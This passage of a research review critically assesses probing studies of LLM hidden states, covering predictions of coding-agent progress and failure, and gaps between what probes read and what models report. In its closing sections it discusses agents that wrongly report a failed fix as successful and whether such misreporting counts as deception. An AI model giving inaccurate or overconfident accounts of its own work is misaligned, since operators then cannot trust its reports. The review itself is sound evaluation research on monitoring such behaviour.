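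An operator deciding whether to stop a run can't recover the tokens already used, so restarting has to do well on a smaller budget than in Bulut's formula. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested this decision on coding agents that had used 20,000 tokens of a 75,000-token limit, which left 55,000 for either the continued run or its replacement. The study compared continuing with 56 restart policies, half of which used a learned predictor of failure and half of which stopped runs at random. Continuing solved more tasks and used fewer tokens than all of them. In one setting, continuing solved 28.71% of attempts, compared with 20.66% for the median policy that used the predictor.

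The predictor improved on random restarts by up to 1.98 percentage points. Most of the gain came from choosing which tasks to stop, and very little came from choosing between attempts at the same task. These results don't show that the agents had a positive advantage in Bulut's sense, because the replacement runs had 55,000 tokens instead of the full 75,000.

Continuing from earlier work can also leave an agent worse off than starting again. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026), agents that resumed after an early tool failure completed 47 of 60 goals, while agents that restarted completed 58 of 60. With Qwen3 4B, agents that resumed completed 24 of 40 goals, and agents that restarted completed all 40. On the study's main model, restarting used 22% less energy per completed goal, even though it meant repeating work.

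The gap was larger for wrong steps that a tool accepted without an error message. Resuming completed 3 of 13 goals, and restarting completed 12 of 13. These figures leave out cases where the agent corrected itself, so the two groups contain different goals. But they fit the calendar example, where the agent gets no sign that its edit is in the wrong place.

A probe that measures progress should therefore be able to score a run lower than the task alone. A signal that only rises as the agent does more work would miss cases where the score should fall.

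### Reading the state of a program

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus give the strongest evidence that probes can read the state of an agent's work. They saved the program after every edit and checked it, instead of sampling continuations. This measures the state of the program rather than the agent's chances of success. An agent that has just found the right file has improved its chances, but the test results stay the same until it makes an edit.

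Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 731 in SWE-bench Pro up to ten times each. This produced 22,714 runs, with a median length of 52 steps, and 79,480 edits. After each edit, the researchers recorded whether the program had four properties:

- It parses or compiles.
- It passes all of the benchmark's tests.
- It fails fewer tests than the original program did.
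- It fails a test that the original program passed.

They recorded the hidden state at every fifth token the agent wrote and gave it the program's labels at that moment, which stay the same until the next edit. They then trained linear probes on the hidden states at five of the models' 40 layers, keeping all runs of a task together in either the training set or the test set. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

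| Property | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.571 | 0.587 | 0.779 | 0.737 |
| Passes all tests | 0.727 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.832 |
| Fails fewer tests | 0.708 | 0.808 | 0.722 | 0.841 |
| Fails a test that used to pass | 0.678 | 0.721 | 0.745 | 0.792 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.50. The middle layers gave the best results for the three properties based on tests.

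The probes for these three properties also worked on the other benchmark without retraining. For Qwen, the probe for passing all tests scored 0.767 when trained on Verified and tested on Pro, and 0.781 in the other direction. Laguna's scores were lower, at 0.645 and 0.669. Transfer typically lowered scores by 0.04 to 0.09 for the probes that predicted a full pass or fewer failures.

The probes for whether the program parses or compiles behaved differently. On SWE-bench Pro, Laguna's hidden states already gave 0.760 after the first layer, but none of these probes transferred well. Pro contains several programming languages, so the probes may have recognised those whose programs often failed the check. That would not have helped on Verified, where the programs are in Python.

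Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the labels at later steps. For Laguna, the AUROC for passing all tests started at about 0.77 on Verified and 0.82 on Pro, and fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 for predictions 25 steps ahead. It then levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60, out to 50 steps. They call this predictive range the agent's "latent programming horizon" and conclude that the agent represents programs it has not yet written.

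A probe could produce this pattern without any information about future edits. The median run has only two edits, so the program is often unchanged ten steps later. A probe that reads the current program would therefore predict the later label fairly well, but less well with more edits in between. Task difficulty could account for the remaining signal at 50 steps, since a program for a hard task is likely to be failing at any point. To show foresight, a probe would have to predict which future edits will change the label.

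### Detecting an edit or detecting a good one

The labelling rule raises a similar problem for predictions about the current program. The researchers treat the original program as the result of an imaginary edit made before the run, so all the text before the first real edit gets the original program's labels. Every hidden state in that text is therefore a negative example for both properties, because the original program fails the benchmark's tests and can't fail fewer tests than itself.

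A probe could score well by detecting only whether the agent has made an edit. Suppose that 40 of 100 hidden states come before the first edit, when the program still fails. Of the 60 later states, 30 belong to programs that pass and 30 to programs that fail. A predictor that gives every later state the same high score ranks each passing state above the 40 early ones and ties it with the 30 later failures. Its AUROC is (40 + 30 × ½) / 70, or about 0.79, even though it can't distinguish a good edit from a bad one.

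This is an inference from the labelling rule, and Silva and colleagues don't report how well such a predictor would do on their runs. It would reach 0.83 only if about two-thirds of the failing states came before the first edit. A probe that also read task difficulty could reach 0.83 with fewer. The agents in these runs rarely made edits. Of Qwen's 4,998 runs on Verified, 2,837 had at most one edit, so the label in those runs could change only at the first edit.

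The first-layer scores fit this explanation. A model has done little processing by the first layer, yet Qwen's hidden states at that layer already predicted fewer failing tests on SWE-bench Pro with an AUROC of 0.740, compared with 0.841 at the best layer. Much of the signal may therefore come from simple features of the text or the run.

Another such feature is how far the run has gone, because a run can produce a passing program only after some work. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard tested whether hidden states contain this information in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They divided written solutions to mathematics problems into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to identify the part from a single token's hidden state. The best probe, on Qwen3-4B, was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On solutions longer than 16,000 tokens,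 which they had left out of the training data, it was right 21.2% of the time.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that the probe may track token position and expected length rather than progress in the reasoning. Their labels also measure only how much of the text is complete, so a solution that ends in a wrong answer still reaches 100%. In coding agents, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues likewise found that hidden states strongly encode the length of the run.

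Shuffling the labels can't reveal either shortcut, just as it can't reveal other spurious features. Testing on new tasks or on the other benchmark doesn't help, since every run there also begins with a failing program. The agents also run their own tests, so a probe may detect the word "passed" in the output the agent has just read. In the calendar example, the probe would then give the wrong fix a high score.

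Researchers could check for these shortcuts with their existing data. They could score the probe only on hidden states from after the first edit, then compare it with two classifiers, one given only the number of edits, steps and tokens so far, and the other given the text of the latest test output. If the probe did clearly better than both, its predictions would be more likely to depend on the program itself.

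### Why the same runs gave near-chance results

The near-chance results of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues on the SWE-bench Verified runs are consistent with the scores of up to 0.83. The probes that Silva and colleagues trained judged the current program, in comparisons across many tasks. The probes in the later study had to use only the first ten turns to separate runs of the same task by their final outcome.

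At such an early stage, an agent may not have edited anything yet, so all the runs of that task would have the same program with the same labels. Even a perfect reading of the program would score 0.5 at separating the runs that later succeed from those that later fail. A probe could read the state of the program well in the middle of a run and still be useless for deciding which runs to stop early.

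### Predicting the success of individual steps

In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues avoided the problem of run length by training a separate probe for each step number. Every example for the step-5 probe comes from step 5, so the step number can't help its predictions. The agent was a version of Llama-2-7B that they had trained on demonstrations. It worked in ALFWorld, the household simulation, and in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments.

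To label a step, the researchers sampled continuations from it and averaged their final rewards. This average corresponds to p(t; B) without the restart term. They then used conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new value with a set of reference values. A step counted as a success if its average was typical of successful reference steps and unusually high for failing ones. The rule for failures was the reverse, and steps that met neither condition got no label. They set a 10% limit on each kind of labelling error.

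On ScienceWorld, the probes classified 83% to 100% of steps correctly for familiar kinds of task and 50% to 100% for new ones. On ALFWorld, they classified 60% to 95% correctly. Kaur and colleagues suggest that ScienceWorld gave better results because it rewards partial completion, which makes the average reward more precise.

The test sets appear to be very small. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 examples for each step number. With 20 examples, an accuracy of 75% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 91%.

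Task difficulty could also explain much of the result, because continuations succeed more often on easy tasks. The probes did best near the start. On new ScienceWorld tasks, accuracy at all four reported layers was 100% at step 2, the agent's first real action, and 75% at steps 8 and 9. At step 10, it was 50% at one layer and 100% at the other three. On ALFWorld, accuracy fell from 95% at step 2 to 75% at step 10. A signal of progress should get stronger as the agent completes more of the task, but a probe can detect the task's difficulty from the start.

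Kaur and colleagues also added the "success" direction to the agent's hidden state at step 3 in ScienceWorld, which raised the agent's accuracy by 1.1%. They describe the result as preliminary, and it is weak evidence that the direction affects the agent's performance.

The change in expected success from one step to the next would be a better target than expected success itself, because anything that stays constant during the run, such as difficulty, largely cancels out. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026) report that a small set of neurons encodes such changes. They call these "dopamine neurons", and they call the neurons that predict the expected reward itself "value neurons". But the value neurons also predict the model's confidence, so an increase in their activity could reflect growing commitment as well as progress.

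### A robot probe that flags the steps before failure

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained probes to detect upcoming failures in runs of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The model attempted five simulated tasks 20 times each and succeeded in 57 of the 100 runs. When the researchers covered part of the image with a black rectangle, it succeeded in 17.

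They then tested whether a linear probe could distinguish the last 15 steps before a failure from the other steps of failed runs. On runs with the covered image, the probe's best AUROC was 0.972, compared with 0.496 for a measure of how much the robot's actions changed when the image changed slightly. Without retraining, the probe scored 0.689 on failed runs in which the researchers had shifted the camera image instead.

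Every run in this comparison failed, so the probe couldn't have got its score by separating successful runs from failed ones. But the steps before a failure tend to come late in a run, especially when the robot runs out of time, so a probe that tracked elapsed time could score well. The training and test runs also shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have scored well because the test situations were nearly the same as those in its training data. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that its predictions could be based on image quality or the stage of the task.

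The probe was also impractical as an alarm, despite its high AUROC. With a threshold that flagged 5% of steps in normal runs, it raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per normal run.

### An experiment that would isolate progress

None of these studies examines whether a probe can predict how an edit changes the test results when the task and position in the run are held fixed. Coding agents are well suited to studying this because researchers can test the program before and after each edit.

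The simplest version would use only the first edit in each run, taking several runs of one task in which that edit came after about the same number of tokens. Researchers would record the hidden state at the last token of the edit, before the agent saw any output, and label the edit by whether it reduced the number of failing tests. All the runs start from the same program, so a probe that detected only difficulty, position or the presence of an edit would score about 0.5.

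Later edits need another control, because by then the programs differ between runs. Researchers would have to compare edits to programs with the same number of failing tests. Otherwise, a probe could predict the change from the program's state before the edit, since a program with many failures has more room to improve. Later edits would also include repair steps, which a coherence probe would probably score too low.

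Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text of the edit would show whether the hidden state contains information that a reader couldn't get from the code. For a smaller sample, researchers could also run continuations from just before and just after each edit to measure the change in p(t; B). This would help identify misleading edits, since an edit can reduce the number of failing tests and still lead the agent into a dead end.

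Much of the data already exists, because Silva and colleagues have published their runs, which include up to ten attempts at each task and test results for every edit. Many tasks will have too few comparable edits with different results, but the full set of 79,480 edits may still contain enough to show whether the probes can distinguish edits that help from edits that don't.

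## When the probe and the model's own words disagree

Suppose a success probe correctly gives the calendar run a low score of 0.1, but the agent wrongly reports that it has fixed the bug. We can say the model knew its fix had failed only if the probe detected something about this particular run and the model could use the same information when it wrote its report.

### Three kinds of gap

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, sorted such gaps into three kinds. They compared two ways of getting answers from GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both early open models. A query takes the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. A probe instead scores each possible answer from the hidden state at its end. Probes were slightly more accurate on average, and some researchers had described the difference as lying. Liu and colleagues distinguished three patterns:

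- Confabulation: the query is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- Deception: the query is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They kept the word from earlier papers without claiming that the models intended to mislead.
- Heterogeneity: the query and the probe do well on different questions.

Confident contradictions were rare on two of the three datasets and common on the third, CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims. The probe also made many mistakes on CREAK. Querying GPT-J gave the right answer 50.4% of the time there, no better than guessing, while its probe was right 71.0% of the time. Liu and colleagues suspect a better prompt would have changed the result.

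Unlike the query, the probe had also been trained on labelled examples. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, querying the fine-tuned model beat probing the original by 4.0 percentage points on CREAK and 6.9 on a set of science questions. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers.

A probe can be better calibrated than a model's stated probabilities without being better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and a forecasting model's stated probabilities had almost the same AUROC, 0.756 and 0.758 respectively. But the probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities, and forecasts stated at 93% were right only 70% of the time. Rescaling the stated probabilities could correct much of that error without access to the model's hidden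 states.

### Confident ratings for wrong solutions

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that models detect their own reasoning errors but express confidence in them. Qwen2.5-3B solved competition mathematics problems in numbered steps. A linear probe trained on 100 problems predicted errors on 200 others with an AUROC of 0.95, using the hidden state at the last token of each solution. The model also rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, averaging 4.55 for wrong answers and 4.87 for right ones.

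In one example, the model had to work out how much milk a farmer's 52 cows produce in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. It correctly calculated 260 litres a day, but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. The model rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe put the chance of an error at 93%.

The ratings were more informative than they look from their averages, with an AUROC of 0.67. A model can give most answers a 5 and still give its few lower ratings mostly to wrong answers. Agreement among five solutions to the same problem had a higher AUROC, 0.82.

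Results for other models were weaker or less certain. The probe scored between 0.72 and 0.85 for the four other models tested on new problems, including a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The highest score, 0.977, came from cross-validation on Qwen2.5-72B's 100 training problems. Oddly, that model solved only 33% of its problems, while the much smaller 3B model from the same family solved 53%.

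A limit on output length could explain this. The paper lists limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens but doesn't report how many solutions reached them. An unfinished solution would count as wrong, and a probe at the last token could easily detect the cutoff.

### Whether the model conceals its errors

To test for concealment, Yuan and colleagues compared two classifiers at the end of the first reasoning step. The hidden-state probe had an AUROC of 0.787, and a classifier based on word frequencies in that step had an AUROC of 0.590. They interpret the difference as evidence that the model's hidden states contain information missing from its written reasoning.

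However, the hidden state depends on both the problem and the first step, while the text classifier's input was only the step. The gap could therefore arise because the hidden state carries information about which problems are hard. A text classifier based on word frequencies is also a poor substitute for a careful reader. Anyone who reads the milk solution can see that it multiplies by 30 days to get a weekly total.

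Yuan and colleagues also report that 65% of wrong solutions were "unfaithful", meaning the model rated its confidence at 4 or higher while the probe put the chance of an error above 50%. Since the average confidence rating for wrong solutions was 4.55, this figure mostly measures how many of them the probe detected.

Comparing solutions to the same problem is a better test. Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and kept the problems with both right and wrong solutions. The table gives the probe's average estimated chance of error for right and wrong solutions, and Cohen's d, the difference between those two averages in standard deviations.

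| Model | Wrong solutions | Right solutions | d | Problems compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 36% | 0.69 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 15% | 0.63 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48% | 28% | 0.55 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% | 45% | 0.13 | 18 |

The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83 for d, which doesn't match its table. For the reasoning model, d was −0.30 on 14 problems, so the probe gave wrong solutions slightly lower chances of error than correct ones, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.447).

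If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, and a d of 0.13 to about 0.54. The 3B model's probe may therefore detect something about individual solutions, but much less than its pooled AUROC of 0.95 suggests. The probe's average score for wrong solutions to these problems was also below 50%, the threshold Yuan and colleagues use for awareness of an error.

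### Four attempts to correct the errors

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the probe to improve the model's answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after each intervention. For steering, it shows the result at the best strength of those tested.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steer away from the "error" direction | 53 → 56 | 60 → 64 |
| Use the probe instead of chance to pick one of 12 solutions | 56 → 62 | 72 → 70 |
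| Ask the model to revise every solution | 60 → 57 | 70 → 67 |
| Replace hidden states with those from a correct solution | 65 → 35 | 33 → 33 |

The paper concludes that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it indicates how good the reasoning is, but editing it can't improve the reasoning. The four experiments support this conclusion to different degrees.

Steering changed the hidden state h as follows, where ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1:

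h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

Setting α = 1 removes the part of h that lies along the error direction. Setting α = 8 reverses that part and makes it seven times as large. The strongest setting gave the 7B model its best result but lowered the 3B model's accuracy by six points. The paper reports no comparison with random directions, so it is hard to tell a small useful effect from noise.

Using the probe to choose among solutions gives better evidence about what it detects. At least one of the 12 solutions was correct for 88% of problems with the 3B model and 91% with the 7B model, so a good selection method could have raised accuracy a lot. Choosing the most common answer gave 75% accuracy with both models. The probe did about as well as choosing at random, as expected if it detects only how difficult a problem is. Even with all 200 test problems, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 3.5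 points, so the probe could still provide a small benefit.

The revision experiment reveals little about the probe, because the model fixed few of its errors even when it was asked to revise. When the researchers requested revisions only for solutions that were actually wrong, accuracy rose by just one point.

The effect of replacing the hidden states is also hard to interpret, because the replacement transfers everything about the other solution, including its words and its place in the argument. Mixing the two states equally reduced the 3B model's accuracy to 0%, which suggests that the intervention disrupted the computation as a whole. Subtracting only the error direction left the 3B model at 65% and raised the 7B model from 33% to 47%. The 7B accuracies are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so the gain is probably two more problems solved.

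If the probe mostly measured problem difficulty, that would explain both the steering result and the selection result. Changing the model's estimate of how hard a problem is wouldn't make the problem easier to solve.

### When a probe helps to choose an answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used a probe to decide when a model should stop reasoning. Reasoning models often reach an answer, then recheck it or try another method. The researchers trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each stretch of reasoning that contained an answer. On a set of mathematics problems, they stopped R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the first answer to which the probe gave more than an 85% chance of being correct. Compared with letting the model finish reasoning, this used 24% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%.

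The method in this work is a rule for stopping a single attempt, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as selection among samples. Part of the saving could come from the probe recognising easy problems, stopping early on those and letting the model continue on hard ones. The rule beat stopping after a fixed number of answers by about five percentage points with similar compute, but that comparison doesn't rule out this explanation, because a fixed number treats easy and hard problems alike.

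A student project by Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, provides clearer evidence that a probe can distinguish attempts at the same problem. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. A probe at the end of the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.98, and its average AUROC within individual problems was 0.93. Using the probe to choose among 16 attempts at each problem raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%, a gain that differences in difficulty between problems can't explain.

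Checking a Countdown answer takes only simple arithmetic, and the model often does this in its written reasoning. The probe may therefore be detecting a result already in the text. Checking a solution to a competition problem is harder, which may be why selection helped in one study and not in the other.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also looked for hidden knowledge in 490 attempts where the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The probe's score fell from 0.856 at the first answer to 0.154 at the last. They take this as evidence that the model wasn't withholding a right answer it still knew, because no trace of the earlier correctness remained. But Yuan and colleagues also call a low score just before a wrong answer hidden error awareness. The experiment shows that the model's state had moved away from the right answer, but not whether the model could have recognised the new one as wrong.

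### Readable information and used information

A probe shows only that information is readable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the hidden state. To show that the model also uses the information, we would have to show that changing it would change what the model does.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested small models on multi-step arithmetic problems after replacing one earlier result with a wrong one. A probe distinguished the altered histories from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98, even though the models almost never expressed doubt. But the same probe did no better than chance (0.47 to 0.53) at predicting which altered problems the models would get wrong because of the error.

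That second result follows largely from the design. Every problem in the comparison contained an error, so a perfect error detector would give them all the same score. A probe trained to predict an error's consequences might do better. Still, the result shows that a probe can correctly detect an error without indicating whether the run will fail.

In other cases, the probe detects a fact about the input that the model should have acted on. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which involved a hazard that needed urgent attention. The model's replies identified 65 of the hazards (45%), while a probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call this a 53-point gap between knowledge and behaviour.

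That subtraction compares an AUROC with the share of hazards found at one threshold, which are different quantities. Also, a doctor wrote 200 of the cases, including 132 of the hazards, while the other 200 were real patient messages, 188 of them harmless. A classifier that only distinguished the doctor's cases from the real messages would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe did better, so it probably detects some hazards, but 0.982 overstates how much the model has inferred about the patients.

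To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers usually steer the model along the probe's direction. If its behavior doesn't change, the model may not use the information, or it may use a different representation of the same information. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) discusses this problem in games and argues that if an accurate estimate is available and the model still acts as though it weren't, the model has failed to turn its belief into action, whatever the mechanism. This argument depends on showing that better actions were available given the estimate, which a failed steering experiment alone doesn't show.

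### When steering works

*The Confidence Manifold* reports that steering can change how often a model is wrong. The researchers added a correctness direction to the hidden states of Qwen2-7B-Instruct while it answered 617 new questions about common misconceptions. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with the strongest steering one way and 52% with the strongest steering the other way. Random directions changed the error rate by 0.8 percentage points and perpendicular ones by 0.3. Five other models showed the same pattern.

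Of the total swing of 9.1 points, about 4 were an improvement over the unsteered model. Yuan and colleagues, who report a failure, found the same improvement in their best result for Qwen2.5-7B. The main difference is that *The Confidence Manifold* includes control directions and more questions, which make a small effect credible.

The same paper distinguishes steering from two other tests. In one, removing the correctness direction from the hidden states reduced the probes to chance performance, which shows that the probes depend on that direction but not that the model does. In the other, the researchers swapped a small part of the hidden state between correct and incorrect examples and measured whether the predicted correctness flipped. The effect was strongest when they swapped between one and five dimensions. Of the three tests, only this one puts a bound on how many dimensions carry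 the effect.

Steering had a much larger effect in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026), a study of web agents. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose actions from a list of those available on live websites. In 32.6% of 2,071 cases, it invented an action that wasn't on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist. A probe at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, predicted this with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering with a probe applied slightly later corrected 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones.

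A corrected action is one that exists on the page, but it may not help with the task. Both the probe and the steering also became much less effective when Aghzal and colleagues presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format, so the direction depends partly on how the prompt presents the choices.

Medical errors have been harder to correct. The best method Basu and colleagues tried on Qwen fixed 19 of the 79 missed hazards but caused the model to miss 4 of the 65 it had found. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe's confidence about a case was uncorrelated with the effect of steering on that case (−0.002). The researchers estimate that 88% of the signal they steered along overlaps with computation the model needs for the task. They suggest using the probe to decide when the model should abstain,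 which only requires that the probe can read the information.

Training can also change whether a direction affects behaviour. Yeung and Ramaswamy found that steering along their Countdown probe's direction was no better than steering along a random one. They then used the probe's score as the reward in further training. Accuracy fell by 22 to 25 points because the model learned stylistic habits that raised the probe's score. After this training, steering along the same direction gave an accuracy 8 points higher than steering along a random one. In the original test, which used only 97 partial solutions, steering along a random direction had changed accuracy by 6 points, so the 8-point difference needs replication.

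### Finding the step where an agent's run went wrong

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar gap in models that diagnose failed agent runs. Seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters read transcripts of failed runs and had to name the earliest step that caused the failure. A linear probe scored the hidden state at the end of each step, and its answer was the step with the highest score. The table shows how often the models and the probe each named the right step, as a range across the seven models.

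| Transcripts | Best prompt | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter, 9 steps on average | 11–24% | 37–48% | 22–38% |
| Longer, 29 steps on average | 4–18% | 18–29% | 11–29% |

Grafting is the researchers' method for changing the model's answer to match its internal signals. It first uses labelled training transcripts to find attention heads that tend to focus on the failing step. On a new transcript, it picks a step based on where these heads focus, then adds a signal for that step's number to other heads that influence the output. The new transcript doesn't need to be labelled.

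Zheng and colleagues call the difference between probes and prompts a "knows-but-won't-say gap". The probe had learned from transcripts with the failing step marked, while the prompted model had seen no such examples. A probe could learn that failures tend to start at certain positions or with certain agents, and the paper doesn't compare the probe with a classifier given only position and agent. Such a pattern would also help grafting, because the researchers use the same labels to choose its voting heads.

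The models were also reading other agents' runs, so the experiment tests how well they diagnose a transcript. It doesn't show that an agent's own hidden states mark a mistake as it happens. The test sets were also small, judging by the accuracies, which are multiples of 1/63 for the shorter transcripts and 1/28 for the longer ones. Larger commercial models did better just by answering. The best found the failing step in 52% of the shorter transcripts and 39% of the longer ones, more than any probe on the small models.

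### Making the report match the internal signal

If a probe is better calibrated than the model's own words, developers could try to make the words match the probe. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) describes a way to do this. A probe first estimates how likely the model is to answer a question correctly. Then, in a separate pass where the model only states its confidence, the method steers the model's hidden state until the stated confidence matches the estimate. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

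Steering easily changed the confidence Llama-3.1-8B stated on mathematics problems. Its average was 45% without steering, and ranged from 18% at one extreme of steering to 86% at the other. But the probe was trained to predict the share of 50 attempts at a question that the model got right, which measures the question's difficulty. The steered confidence can therefore be well calibrated across questions and still not show that a particular answer is wrong.

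Miao and Ungar argue that the model has accurate information but fails to express it. Part of their evidence is that the probe directions for accuracy and stated confidence are almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04. But the cosine reached 0.26 when they calculated the directions from differences between averages instead. Because the angle depends on the method, it is weak evidence that the model stores the two separately.

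In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to train Gemma 3 4B to report its confidence more accurately. The model gave almost every trivia answer near-maximum confidence, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while probes on its hidden states reached up to 0.837. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and trained the model to state a confidence based on how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

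Cacioli's preregistered plan failed. It kept only questions where the most common answer was right, so nearly every training example had high confidence, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. When Cacioli repeated the training with all the questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774. With the confidence targets shuffled, it was 0.501, so practice with the format alone doesn't explain the gain.

After training, almost all of the model's reports were either 5% or 95%. Its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, almost the same drop as under the registered plan. The targets again measured how hard each question was for the model. The experiment shows that training can make a model's reports more informative, but it doesn't show that the model learned to use the signal that the probes read.

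### What a gap allows one to conclude

Several claims are possible when a probe predicts failure and the model reports success, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The hidden states help to predict failures that the reports miss | The probe improves the ranking of new tasks after the reports have been rescaled |
| They contain information about this attempt | The probe separates right and wrong attempts at the same task |
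| The text doesn't reveal that information | A capable reader with the task and the full text does worse than the probe |
| The model uses the information | Changing it alters behaviour more than a random change of the same size |
| The report contradicts information that the model uses | The model acts on the warning, for example by running an extra check, while still reporting confidence |

Yuan and colleagues provide good evidence for the first claim on one model and weak evidence for the second. Yeung and Ramaswamy support the second on Countdown. *The Confidence Manifold* and the web-agent study support the fourth for particular directions, but a direction that changes behaviour may carry information beyond what the probe was trained to read.

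None of these studies supports the last claim, which is closest to what people mean when they say a model knows it has failed and won't admit it. Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it commits to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. This counts against the claim, since a model that rates a wrong answer highly usually stands by it. Calling the report deceptive would also require evidence that the model makes false reports because of their effect on the reader.

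If a probe has predicted failures reliably on similar tasks, a low score gives an operator good reason to inspect the agent's work before accepting its report, whether or not the model could have given the warning itself.
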